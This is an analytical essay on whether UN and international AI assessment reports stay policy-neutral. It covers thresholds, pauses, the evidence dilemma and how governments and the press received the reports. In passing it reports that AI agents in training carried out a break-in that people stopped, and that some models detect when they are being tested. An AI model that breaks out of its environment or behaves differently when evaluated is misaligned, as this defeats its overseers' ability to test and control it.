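Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, thinks governments left too much undecided. He wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026 that they could not agree on detailed operating principles and "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". At the IPCC and the biodiversity panel, member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and the role of experts, whereas the UN AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write these rules and then apply them to their own work.

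The preliminary report supports some of his concern. It describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". A reader cannot tell whether one member objected to a paragraph or fifteen did, or what they objected to. This information is important because experts disagree so much about AI. The IPCC's rules would require the report to include differing scientific views.

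The resolution also has no rules about what members may say in public, and the lack of such rules caused trouble for the IPCC under Pachauri. The press release for the thematic brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes panel member Qinghua Lu as saying, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Few people would disagree with this mild recommendation, but the brief itself makes no recommendations.

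Oweke also worries about industry influence. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, although nearly all governments wanted to protect the panel from such companies. The resolution makes members disclose these ties but does not forbid them. Because the panel works by broad consensus, it may soften a sentence to win the agreement of four members, even though they could not outvote the other 36. IPCC authors do the same for governments. There is still a case for including these members, because companies know things about their unreleased systems that nobody else does. The panel would be easier to trust if it published how it handles a finding that affects a member's employer.

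Independence from governments was much more contentious. Developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a bigger part in nominating its experts. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, according to Oweke, who negotiated for the other side. In the 1980s, though, the United States insisted on putting governments in charge of assessing climate science, so countries' views on scientific independence seem to depend a good deal on whether they expect to like the findings.

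### Other designs

Governments could have chosen something between a veto and no say. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an Advisory Council that could amend the report if two-thirds of its members agreed to each change. The council would also approve the final text, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. This was meant to encourage "political buy-in".

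If such a council had 30 voting members, deleting a sentence would take 20 votes, whereas at the IPCC one determined government can be enough. Eleven members could still block the whole report, but they would have to do it openly and lose the parts they liked. Such a council would probably have saved some of Stavins's section on cooperation. It might not have saved the income figures, which had many more opponents. A government that lost the vote would not feel that it owned the result, so the proposal gives up some of the ownership that makes IPCC approval valuable.

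In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues for building consensus among scientists first. NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. Bommasani, who has also written for the Safety Report, argues that the report gathers evidence and notes where experts already agree, but that no institution brings disagreeing experts together to work out a common position. He suggests that NeurIPS try a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with audience surveys before and after. These would cover technical questions that policy depends on, such as which tests of AI models are reliable, but not broader ones such as whether to regulate AI now.

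Bommasani wrote before the UN AI Panel existed, but his proposal would still add something, because a survey of thousands of researchers would show how widely a view is held better than a statement from 40 people can. It would not increase government ownership, though. NeurIPS also relies heavily on money from the AI industry, which he believes conflict-of-interest rules can manage. He concedes that the search for consensus can push extreme possibilities out of a report, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. For those risks, it would be more useful to publish the spread of opinion than to keep negotiating until everyone could sign.

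*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts on modelling the risks of AI. Participants liked the idea of one body that would draw together many independent risk models, as the IPCC does for the climate. But they thought the IPCC's consensus structure had left it open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and they expected an AI body to face the same pressure.

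The IPCC's record supports part of this. Governments kept the burning embers diagram out of the 2007 summary, but the largest cuts they made in Berlin were to findings about who emits greenhouse gases and how well treaties had worked. Governments have been better at hiding their own responsibility than at making the danger look smaller. An AI body that needed their approval might therefore be able to publish a frightening estimate of risk but struggle to say which countries' companies were causing the risk.

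Jackson and her colleagues doubt that any design can avoid trade-offs, since broad participation makes a body more legitimate but also lets more people obstruct it. They also expect pressure from AI developers, which have commercial reasons to present their systems as safe. Governments do not approve the text of the AI reports, but that does not protect the reports from pressure by developers.

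## What AI reports can say about pauses, thresholds and regulation

Governments do not approve the text of the two AI reports, so whether the reports stay neutral depends on how their authors word them. Readers can check this better by asking what kind of statement each sentence makes about a policy than by searching for the word "should". That search would miss recommendations phrased in other ways and pick up sentences that recommend nothing.

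### Four kinds of sentence

Suppose that a report discusses a rule requiring AI developers to tell the government about serious accidents. The report can describe the option, for example by noting that California has such a rule. It can give the rule's measured effect, for example that officials learned of twice as many accidents in the following year. It can state what a goal requires, for example that officials can learn of accidents inside a company only if somebody tells them. Or it can recommend that every government adopt the rule.

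Evidence can in principle settle whether a description, a measured effect or a conditional finding is true. Recommendations also depend on goals, so a neutral report leaves them out. The report can still be unbalanced, for example if it describes ten voluntary schemes and one law, or covers what a law costs but not what it prevents.

Both AI reports contain all four kinds, although the only clear recommendation listed here from the Safety Report is in a foreword:

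| Kind of sentence | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 Safety Report | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, preliminary report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describes an option | Some company safety frameworks include pausing development | Providers of high-risk AI in the EU will have to report serious incidents |
| Reports a measured effect | Companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly | Pupils practising with a guided AI tutor improved by 127%, against 48% with an ordinary chatbot |
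| States what a goal requires | To realise AI's full potential, "risks must be effectively managed" | Realising AI's opportunities safely "requires dedicated investments and policies" |
| Recommends | Evidence gaps "must be addressed" (a minister's foreword) | "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" |

Neither of the effects measured in the table is the effect of a law. Bengio and his colleagues write that it is too early to assess in detail what the new laws in Europe, South Korea and California have achieved. The UN AI Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and finds that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Measured effects of policies are therefore the findings that the reports can least often provide, though they are the most useful to a government choosing a policy.

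### What a word search finds

In these reports, "requires" can describe a law, as when Bengio and colleagues write that the EU AI Act requires some developers to assess effects on fundamental rights. It can also state a practical necessity, such as that understanding a system's risk requires examining how people actually use it. Neither sentence recommends anything. "Should" is also ambiguous. It can give sensible advice without recommending a policy, as when the UN AI Panel warns that users should not take a chatbot's confidence as evidence that it is right.

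The Safety Report keeps fairly strictly to its rule. It calls its section on risk management "descriptive" and places policy recommendations outside its scope. It uses "should" when asking whether some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, should face extra requirements, such as more testing before release, or get exemptions. Including both possibilities keeps the question neutral.

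They also attribute opinions to other people, writing, for example, that researchers "have argued" that independent audits could strengthen risk management. This is a true statement about researchers, but many readers will take it as advice. Attribution is neutral only if they look equally hard for researchers who disagree. They did this well on international coordination, setting its benefits against slow negotiations, lost sovereignty and fewer chances for countries to experiment.

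The foreword in the table is by Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, who also calls international cooperation "essential". Bengio's team is not responsible for his opinions, but anyone quoting the report could easily mistake them for its findings.

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is much less careful. The panel writes that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, are a step change that "demands action". It wants rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to ensure that "we, as a society" do not build and deploy systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Taken literally, that goal is stricter than a pause, because it has no end date. The panel probably did not mean it literally, but it should not make such a broad recommendation in passing in a report where it promises not to prescribe policy.

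The panel's claim about "dedicated investments and policies" is harder to classify. It is phrased as a conditional finding that if people are to enjoy AI's benefits safely, governments or others must invest and make policies. But hardly anyone rejects that goal, so in practice the sentence works as a recommendation. The policies are also supposed to "incentivize equitable access and reward innovation", which are separate goals that a country could�leave out while still pursuing safety. The IPCC's finding that limiting warming requires limiting carbon dioxide is based on physics, whereas the panel has no comparable model connecting its policies to its goals.

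Its clearest departure from the rule concerns children. The panel writes that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health and "will not protect adults". Both claims may be true, but together they argue against a ban, and a ban on use by minors isn't meant to protect adults. The panel doesn't mention here that a ban might protect children, though the same report describes a 14-year-old's death after conversations with a chatbot. The panel instead recommends legal incentives for safer systems, which may well be the better policy, but a neutral report would have set out the case for both.

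### Borrowing from other industries

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI follows the rule more closely in its thematic brief on the break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing. The panel offers practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options "rather than issuing recommendations".

This is a good method because regulation has measured effects in other industries, which AI still lacks. If anonymous reporting of near misses has made flying safer, a government can consider whether it would work for AI. But choosing which industries to compare is a judgment that affects what readers conclude. Aviation and nuclear power are heavily regulated because accidents in them can kill people, and a reader who sees AI next to them will probably conclude that AI needs similar rules. A comparison with publishing or ordinary software would suggest lighter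 rules. Comparing AI with dangerous industries is still reasonable after a break-in by AI agents.

A report can list a policy option but give it little weight. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief favours technical fixes over holding companies liable. The panel did include liability, calling it "one established way" to make those responsible pay for unsafe activity, but then raised difficulties such as proving what caused a harm. Those difficulties are real, and the panel also conceded that technical controls do not work perfectly, so both options came with caveats. Tucker and colleagues' complaint that the brief concentrates on technical controls is more serious, because a minister who reads mostly about those controls will probably consider mostly those controls, even though the brief recommends nothing.

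### Where to set a threshold

A regulatory threshold turns a continuous quantity, such as the computation used to train a model, into a yes-or-no test. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. The developer's duties then include assessing and reducing serious risks. California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025 to regulate the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times as many, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train therefore crosses the European threshold but not the Californian one.

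Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. Lawmakers use computation because developers can estimate it before a model exists, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Bengio and colleagues point out that a threshold based on training computation increasingly misses improvements, because developers now improve models partly by letting them compute for longer when they answer a question.

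An example with invented numbers shows what evidence can contribute to choosing a threshold. Suppose that five of the models on the market are hazardous, and that a government is considering two thresholds:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | 40 | 10 |
| Hazardous models covered | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless models covered | 36 | 8 |
| Hazardous models missed | 1 | 3 |

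The low threshold catches two more hazardous models, but it also puts 28 more harmless ones under regulation. Let *h* be the cost of regulating a harmless model and *m* the cost of missing a hazardous one. The low threshold is better if

36*h* + *m* < 8*h* + 3*m*, or equivalently *m* > 14*h*

The low threshold is therefore better only if missing a hazard is more than 14 times as bad as regulating a harmless model. That ratio follows from the counts, so a neutral report could include it. Whether missing a hazard is that much worse is a value judgement, which philosophers discuss under the term "inductive risk", and the report should leave it to the government.

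The calculation assumes that regulating a hazardous model removes all of its danger. If regulation removes only half, the low threshold leaves the equivalent of three unregulated hazards and the high one leaves four. The low threshold then covers 28 more harmless models to prevent one more hazard's worth of harm, so the ratio doubles to 28. Without measurements of how much harm regulation prevents, even a government that knows its exact attitude to risk cannot tell which threshold suits it.

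The right threshold also depends on what happens to a developer who crosses it, so a threshold that is sensible for requiring a safety plan may be far too low for requiring a pause. If the developer has to publish a safety plan at a cost of $1 million, the low threshold is worth having once a missed hazard costs more than $14 million. If the developer has to stop work and loses $500 million, a missed hazard has to cost more than $7 billion.

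The real counts are much less certain than these. Bengio and his colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how risky a model will be in use. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Researchers could count the models a threshold covers but would struggle to say how many are hazardous.

### Thresholds that companies set

Developers also set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do rather than on how much computation went into it. Many are "if-then commitments", in which a company promises, for example, to add certain safeguards if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. These promises resemble conditional findings, such as a finding that certain safeguards are needed to meet a goal. But that finding is wrong if the goal can be met without the safeguards, whereas a company breaks its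 promise only by failing to add them.

In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds. Requiring evidence of safety rather than evidence of danger is a value choice, and arguably a good one. Another company with the same evidence could require proof of danger before adding safeguards, and release the model without them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that companies define these thresholds themselves and that nobody outside the companies verifies them in a standard way.

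Some companies judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and his colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. Suppose a company will not release any model that raises some risk by more than 5 percent. It could still release ten models in a row that each raise the risk by 2 percent, and the total would rise by about 22 percent. A report can point this out without recommending whether to limit marginal or total risk, and a government that had considered only one model at a time might well change its mind.

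### What evidence could say about a pause

A pause is a temporary halt to developing or releasing AI systems above some level of capability. A report could explain much about a pause without recommending it, starting with what would stop. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta promised not to release a model at its "high" risk level and to stop developing one at its "critical" level. The agents behind the thematic brief were still in training and testing, so a pause on releases alone would not have prevented the break-in.

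A pause also needs a careful definition of the systems it covers. Bengio and his colleagues classify AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI. A law that paused "general-purpose AI" in their sense could therefore stop work that helps researchers design drugs, which few advocates of a pause want. A pause that applied only above some amount of training computation would cover too little, since developers could go on improving the models they already had.

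Whether anyone could verify a pause is partly a technical question. Advanced AI depends on a short supply chain in which one company dominates the design of the best chips, another their production, and a third the machines used to make them. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. This concentration would make inspection easier than if thousands of small laboratories could train leading models. Researchers are also working on hardware-based methods to confirm which computations chips are running, but these methods cannot detect every violation, and some need special chips. Training one model across many sites, which is still at an early experimental stage, could also make violations easier to hide.

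The effect of a pause also depends on who takes part. At the start of 2026, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If only the leading companies paused for a year, open-weight developers would catch up if they kept up their pace, but they might slow down without leaders to learn from. The finding is still useful to a government considering a pause on its own companies alone.

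The cost of a pause is harder to estimate. Of the forecasts cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the lowest is that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, and the highest is that it will add 5 to 7 percent to output. If the gains arrived evenly, a year's delay would cost roughly 0.1 percent of output on the low forecast and up to 0.7 percent on the high one. A pause on the most capable general-purpose systems need not delay the benefits of specialised medical tools, such as the AI that has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness.

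People would also disagree about which effects count as costs. In one scenario the panel cites, full automation raises output about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. A pause would delay the gains for shareholders and the losses for people who live on their wages. An economist can estimate both effects, but adding them up requires deciding how much weight to give each group.

A government would also have to say what ends the pause. A fixed date is easy to enforce, but researchers may have learned nothing useful by then. The alternative is a condition, as in OpenAI's framework, where development at the "critical" level halts until safeguards meet a set standard. Scientists cannot yet give robust, numerical assurance that an AI system will avoid particular kinds of harmful behaviour, so a pause that requires proof of safety may never end. If models only have to pass the existing tests,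 the pause may end too early, because models can pass tests and still behave badly in use. A report could help by listing the existing tests and how often each one is wrong.

Even with all this evidence, a government could not decide whether to pause on the evidence alone. It would also have to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and how to weigh a patient waiting for a new drug against a disaster that may never happen. The panel's thematic brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Even if it gave a reliable probability, two governments could reasonably make opposite choices.

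### Does the evidence dilemma favour early action?

Both AI reports describe an evidence dilemma, but in different ways. Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that policymakers need evidence to decide well, but that by the time it exists, "it might be too late". The Panel says little about the danger of acting early, so its version leans slightly towards early action.

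The dilemma itself does not favour either course. Suppose that a rule costs 10 units and fully prevents a harm of 100, and that there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real. Acting now costs 10. If the government waits for evidence, it pays nothing when the danger turns out not to be real. When the danger is real, the government pays 10 if the evidence arrives in time and suffers 100 if it does not. With *q* as the chance that a real danger strikes before the evidence arrives, the expected cost of waiting is

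0.2 × [100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] = 2 + 18*q*

If the danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, the government should wait unless *q*, the chance that a real danger would do harm before the evidence arrived, is above 44 percent. If the danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, acting now is better once *q* passes 11 percent. The case for early action therefore depends on both probabilities.

The reports contain evidence that AI develops faster than researchers can assess it. Major laws usually take years, while leading models improve noticeably from month to month. In February 2026, using research published before December 2025, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. By September, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio was saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue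 it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The two statements are compatible because people stopped the agents. But a government that relied on the February report would have had outdated information by the summer.

But early rules can be hard to remove. The calculation also depends on the rule working. An ineffective rule costs 10, prevents nothing, and may lead a government to believe it has dealt with the problem. Supporters of strong AI regulation have reason to worry about a weak early law, because it could use up the political will for a better one.

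Governments can also choose an option between waiting and full regulation, such as requiring companies to report incidents or publish their safety tests. This costs relatively little and produces the missing evidence, and several jurisdictions have started to do it. If a reporting rule cost 1 unit and lowered *q* from 50 percent to 20, the expected cost of waiting in the example would fall from 11 to 5.6, or 6.6 with the cost of the rule included. That is less than the cost of waiting without the rule or the 10 for full regulation now. The word "dilemma" is therefore a little misleading, since it suggests that governments have only two bad choices.

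### Whether leaving out a pause is neutral

The preliminary report's main text mentions neither a pause nor a moratorium, although the idea is well known. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio, now the panel's co-chair, signed it.

The panel has some good reasons for leaving out pauses. It wrote its report quickly and states that the report does not cover every opportunity and risk. No government has tried a general pause on advanced AI, so there are no results to review. But the panel does discuss other policies that nobody has tested properly, including a ban on generative AI for minors. AI reports also discuss severe loss of control, despite a lack of direct evidence. Bengio and his colleagues use laboratory studies, modelling and theory to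 assess such future risks, and the same sort of evidence could support a page on pauses.

A pause also follows naturally from how the panel describes the problem. If AI develops faster than evidence about it, a government can help gather evidence faster or slow development. The panel explains how better tests and incident databases could speed up evidence-gathering, but does not examine a pause as a way to slow development. A reader could easily conclude that development will continue at its present speed whatever governments do, which is an assumption about policy that also suits the companies developing AI.

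If the panel had analysed pauses at length and never mentioned voluntary commitments, AI companies would have rightly called the report biased. Surveying the main alternatives to a pause but leaving out the pause itself is biased in the same way.

Salvaggio (2026) makes a broader argument of this kind in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He thinks the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that this apparent attempt at neutrality is itself political. As he admits, the panel says elsewhere that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, which somewhat weakens his case. By contrast, no other passage in the preliminary report makes up for the missing discussion of a pause.

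A panel may have a tactical reason not to discuss a pause. In Campbell and Kay's experiments, people doubted a problem more when they disliked the solution attached to it, so opponents of a pause might reject the panel's findings about risk if its report also discussed a pause. They could also easily use Bengio's signature on the 2023 letter against the panel. This is a reason to write the passage carefully and perhaps to have someone other than Bengio draft it. But a panel that leaves out an option because of how opponents may react is trying to protect itself, and it gives readers a less complete account of their choices.

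### California recommends principles but not a bill

Authors can also recommend the general shape of a policy and leave the details to lawmakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, did this. It followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto in September 2024 of SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

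The group declined to argue for or against any particular bill, but its report was not neutral in the IPCC's sense, because it recommended more transparency from developers, whistleblower protection, independent assessment and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These recommendations were general, so a legislator who followed them would still have to decide which companies to cover, what they must publish and how large the fines should be.

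SB 53 adopted much of this advice. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require independent audits. The law's opening findings credit the working group with recommending sound principles. But the bill existed before the final report came out, and its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047. The experts probably made it easier for Wiener and Newsom to agree on a version, but they did not put AI regulation on California's agenda.

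SB 1047 and SB 53 both used a computation threshold of 10^26 operations. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom complained that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold but imposed much lighter duties. This fits the worked example, in which a threshold that is too low for a burdensome rule can be acceptable for a lighter one. The experts had also advised that computation works best in combination with other measures, and SB 53 combines it with revenue.

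Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the California report's lead writers, also belonged to the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report. They helped write recommendations for California but followed a rule against making specific ones in the Safety Report. The difference came from the mandates, since neither the science nor the writers' abilities had changed much between the reports. California's experts were advising one government that had asked for advice and could act on it, as Britain's Climate Change Committee does. The UN AI Panel writes for governments that disagree about whether to regulate AI at all.

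The panel could still borrow from California's approach without recommending anything. For each principle, it could state what a government that shares the goal would have to do. For example, a government that wants to learn about dangerous incidents at small companies cannot limit its reporting rule to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A government that is content to hear only from the largest developers can keep the limit. Both governments could use this statement without accepting each other's policy.

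## How governments, the press and critics received the AI reports

The United States objected to the UN AI Panel before it had written anything. When the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 experts recommended by the Secretary-General, the American representative asked for a recorded vote. She called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She argued that the UN should keep to its core missions and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

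The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Support was unusually broad, although 72 of the Assembly's 193 members took no part in the vote.

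### What the United States objected to

Lauren Lovelace of the US mission told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She also warned that authoritarian regimes might influence international bodies, and complained of "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members. The panel had not yet made any recommendations, because it did not meet until March.

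The neutrality rule evidently did not reassure Lovelace's government, though it should have answered her first complaint, since a panel that only reviews evidence does not dictate anything. The United States objected to the Global Dialogue as well as the panel, and seems to have seen them as two parts of one attempt to govern AI. Luetkemeyer made a similar argument against the IPCC in 2011, when he objected to what other people might do with its findings.

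The panel's mandate in February was the same as in the previous August, when the United States let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote. American diplomats were willing to stand alone that day, since they forced a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A month later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to govern AI, the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. The promise not to prescribe policy may have made the resolution easier to accept in August, but it did not keep American support for long.

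Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because, it said, the Russian member had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. This was good advice, but the panel had not fully followed it by July, when it published a report that does not show how many members disagreed with any finding.

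### American support for the Safety Report

The United States also declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, published nine days before the vote on the panel. The US Department of Commerce had supported the 2025 edition. Bengio said American officials gave feedback on drafts of the new edition but would not back the final version. IISD, a research institute that runs a policy news service, does not include the United States in its list of countries on the report's advisory panel.

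The American government did not explain its decision, but a general retreat from international bodies seems more likely than an objection to the text. It had just left the IPCC and dozens of other international organisations, and it opposed the UN AI Panel when there was no text to object to. Bengio's team also wrote the first edition while Biden was president and the second while Trump was. The rule against recommendations was much the same in both, so American support seems to have depended on who was president.

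### The November vote

In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirms that the UN has a role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, and it addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Anyone who compares this result with the 117 to 2 in February might conclude that the panel had lost most of its support in nine months. But some of the governments that opposed the draft had been among the panel's supporters:

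| Government | On the UN AI Panel in February | On the Russian draft in November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Voted against appointing the members | Objected that it favoured particular technologies |
| Paraguay | Voted against appointing the members | Voted against |
| Norway, Switzerland | Welcomed the panel | Voted against |
| United Kingdom | Voted in favour, asked for published procedures | Objected that it lacked consensus |
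| Mexico | Welcomed the balance of the membership | Voted in favour |
| Russia | Voted in favour | Introduced it |

The opponents' reasons had little to do with the panel's work. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but still reminded the committee to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

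None of these governments cited a finding or a recommendation by the panel. The American complaint about favouring particular technologies does concern neutrality, but it was aimed at the Russian draft. A government could vote against the draft because it thought well of the panel and wanted to leave its mandate alone, or because it wanted the UN out of AI altogether.

### Whether the American position changed

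The United States attended the Global Dialogue in July, but only at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a White House adviser speaking there about adoption, economic growth and liberty. In September, President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", which put him at odds even with Xi Jinping, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). The same week, Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, was open to oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026).

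The United States made a narrow agreement with China about AI incidents that autumn, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions. In June, Trump had signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. His administration was therefore willing to address AI's dangers at home and directly with China, but it rejected the UN as the place to do so and was still objecting to UN texts in November. If the United States objects to the venue itself, the panel cannot win it over by changing its wording.

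Other governments were more interested in which subjects the panel covered. China wanted capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less expertise and equipment, to be a "core issue" for the panel. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A report mostly about loss of control will therefore disappoint some governments, even if it makes no recommendations.

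Modest evidence also suggests that the reports were useful. At a private meeting of policy experts in July, several participants credited the panel with extending the UN's discussion of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Some also thought the two reports had helped different forums converge on a similar list of risks. Tanner and colleagues report these views without naming the participants, so it is hard to know who held them.

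### "Do not wait"

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July at a press conference with UN Secretary-General António Guterres. He drew "a single lesson" from it, that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have. He told governments "do not wait", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. He then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence.

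Guterres was free to give this advice, because the rule binds the panel and not the Secretary-General. But his advice does not follow from the evidence dilemma, which leaves open whether acting early is better. Since he gave it while presenting the report, many people will have taken it for the panel's. UN News' *‘The science is here’* covered the report and his advice in the same story. It also quoted Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, as saying that the risks were already "too high", which is a judgement about how much risk people should accept.

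The reporters kept asking for recommendations. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. One from AFP said that 30 years ago the IPCC had also mostly explained the science, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since started telling governments what to do. Ressa admitted that declining to recommend anything "may sound like a cop-out". But she said, less than five months after the United States had voted against the panel, that it made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

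Bengio said that if the panel made recommendations, its work would become "very politicized", which would "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He argued that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

The IPCC example supports a different conclusion from his. The IPCC already avoids recommendations, and governments still fight over its summaries because they have to approve them. This is a good reason to keep governments out of the drafting, as both AI reports do, but it does not show that avoiding recommendations prevents political disputes.

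The co-chairs also found it hard to avoid policy when answering questions. When a Reuters reporter suggested that poorer countries would need a broader initiative, Bengio replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah." Ressa said that the most urgent shift in governance was from moderating content to changing how systems are built, and that the report was "very firm" on this. Both answers may be right, but they are policy advice. Ressa handled the difficulty better at another point, when she said she was not speaking as a chair before urging reporters to take the matter to the public.

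### From a finding to a headline

The message of the September thematic brief changed in a similar way when it was reported. The panel had reviewed safeguards from other industries as options, but UN News ran the headline "UN panel calls for stronger safeguards" (also available from Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). The call probably came from one member, Qinghua Lu, who said in the press release that "we" needed to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones, but UN News attributed it to the whole panel.

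*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes the panel's annual reports as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". UN News made a smaller change at the end of its story, where it used nearly the same description but left those words out. It also left out the panel's caution that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control. The writers worked for the UN and had no reason to misrepresent the panel, so hostile journalists could hardly be expected to take more care.

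The Safety Report had the same problem. IISD wrote that it "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk and "calls for" stronger infrastructure, although Bengio's team had ruled out specific policy recommendations. A finding about layering is easy to mistake for a recommendation. Suppose that three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and that their failures are unrelated. One safeguard lets through 100 attacks in 1,000, and all three together let through one. This calculation shows the effect of layering, but recommending it also requires a judgment that stopping the other 99 attacks is worth the cost of two more safeguards, and readers can easily miss that judgment in the word "recommends".

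China Daily avoided this mistake, reporting that the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, said the same. Nobody seems to have counted how often each version appeared, and a few stories can't show which was more common.

These headlines matter to the claim that neutrality protects a report because most people will see only the headline. Someone who dislikes regulation and reads that the panel "calls for stronger safeguards" has as much reason to distrust the panel as if it had recommended them. The panel can defend itself by pointing to its text when a diplomat or careful journalist accuses it of prescribing policy, but that defence doesn't work with readers who never open the report.

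### Bengio's own views

Bengio has much stronger opinions about AI policy than either report expresses. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support.

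The letter came before he had any role in either assessment. The 2025 statement is more awkward, because he was then chairing the Safety Report, and the new edition came out less than four months later. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that around that time he argued that an international agreement on AI governance was in every country's rational interest, as it had been with nuclear risks. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned the Security Council about AI acting outside human control, a danger that "none can contain alone".

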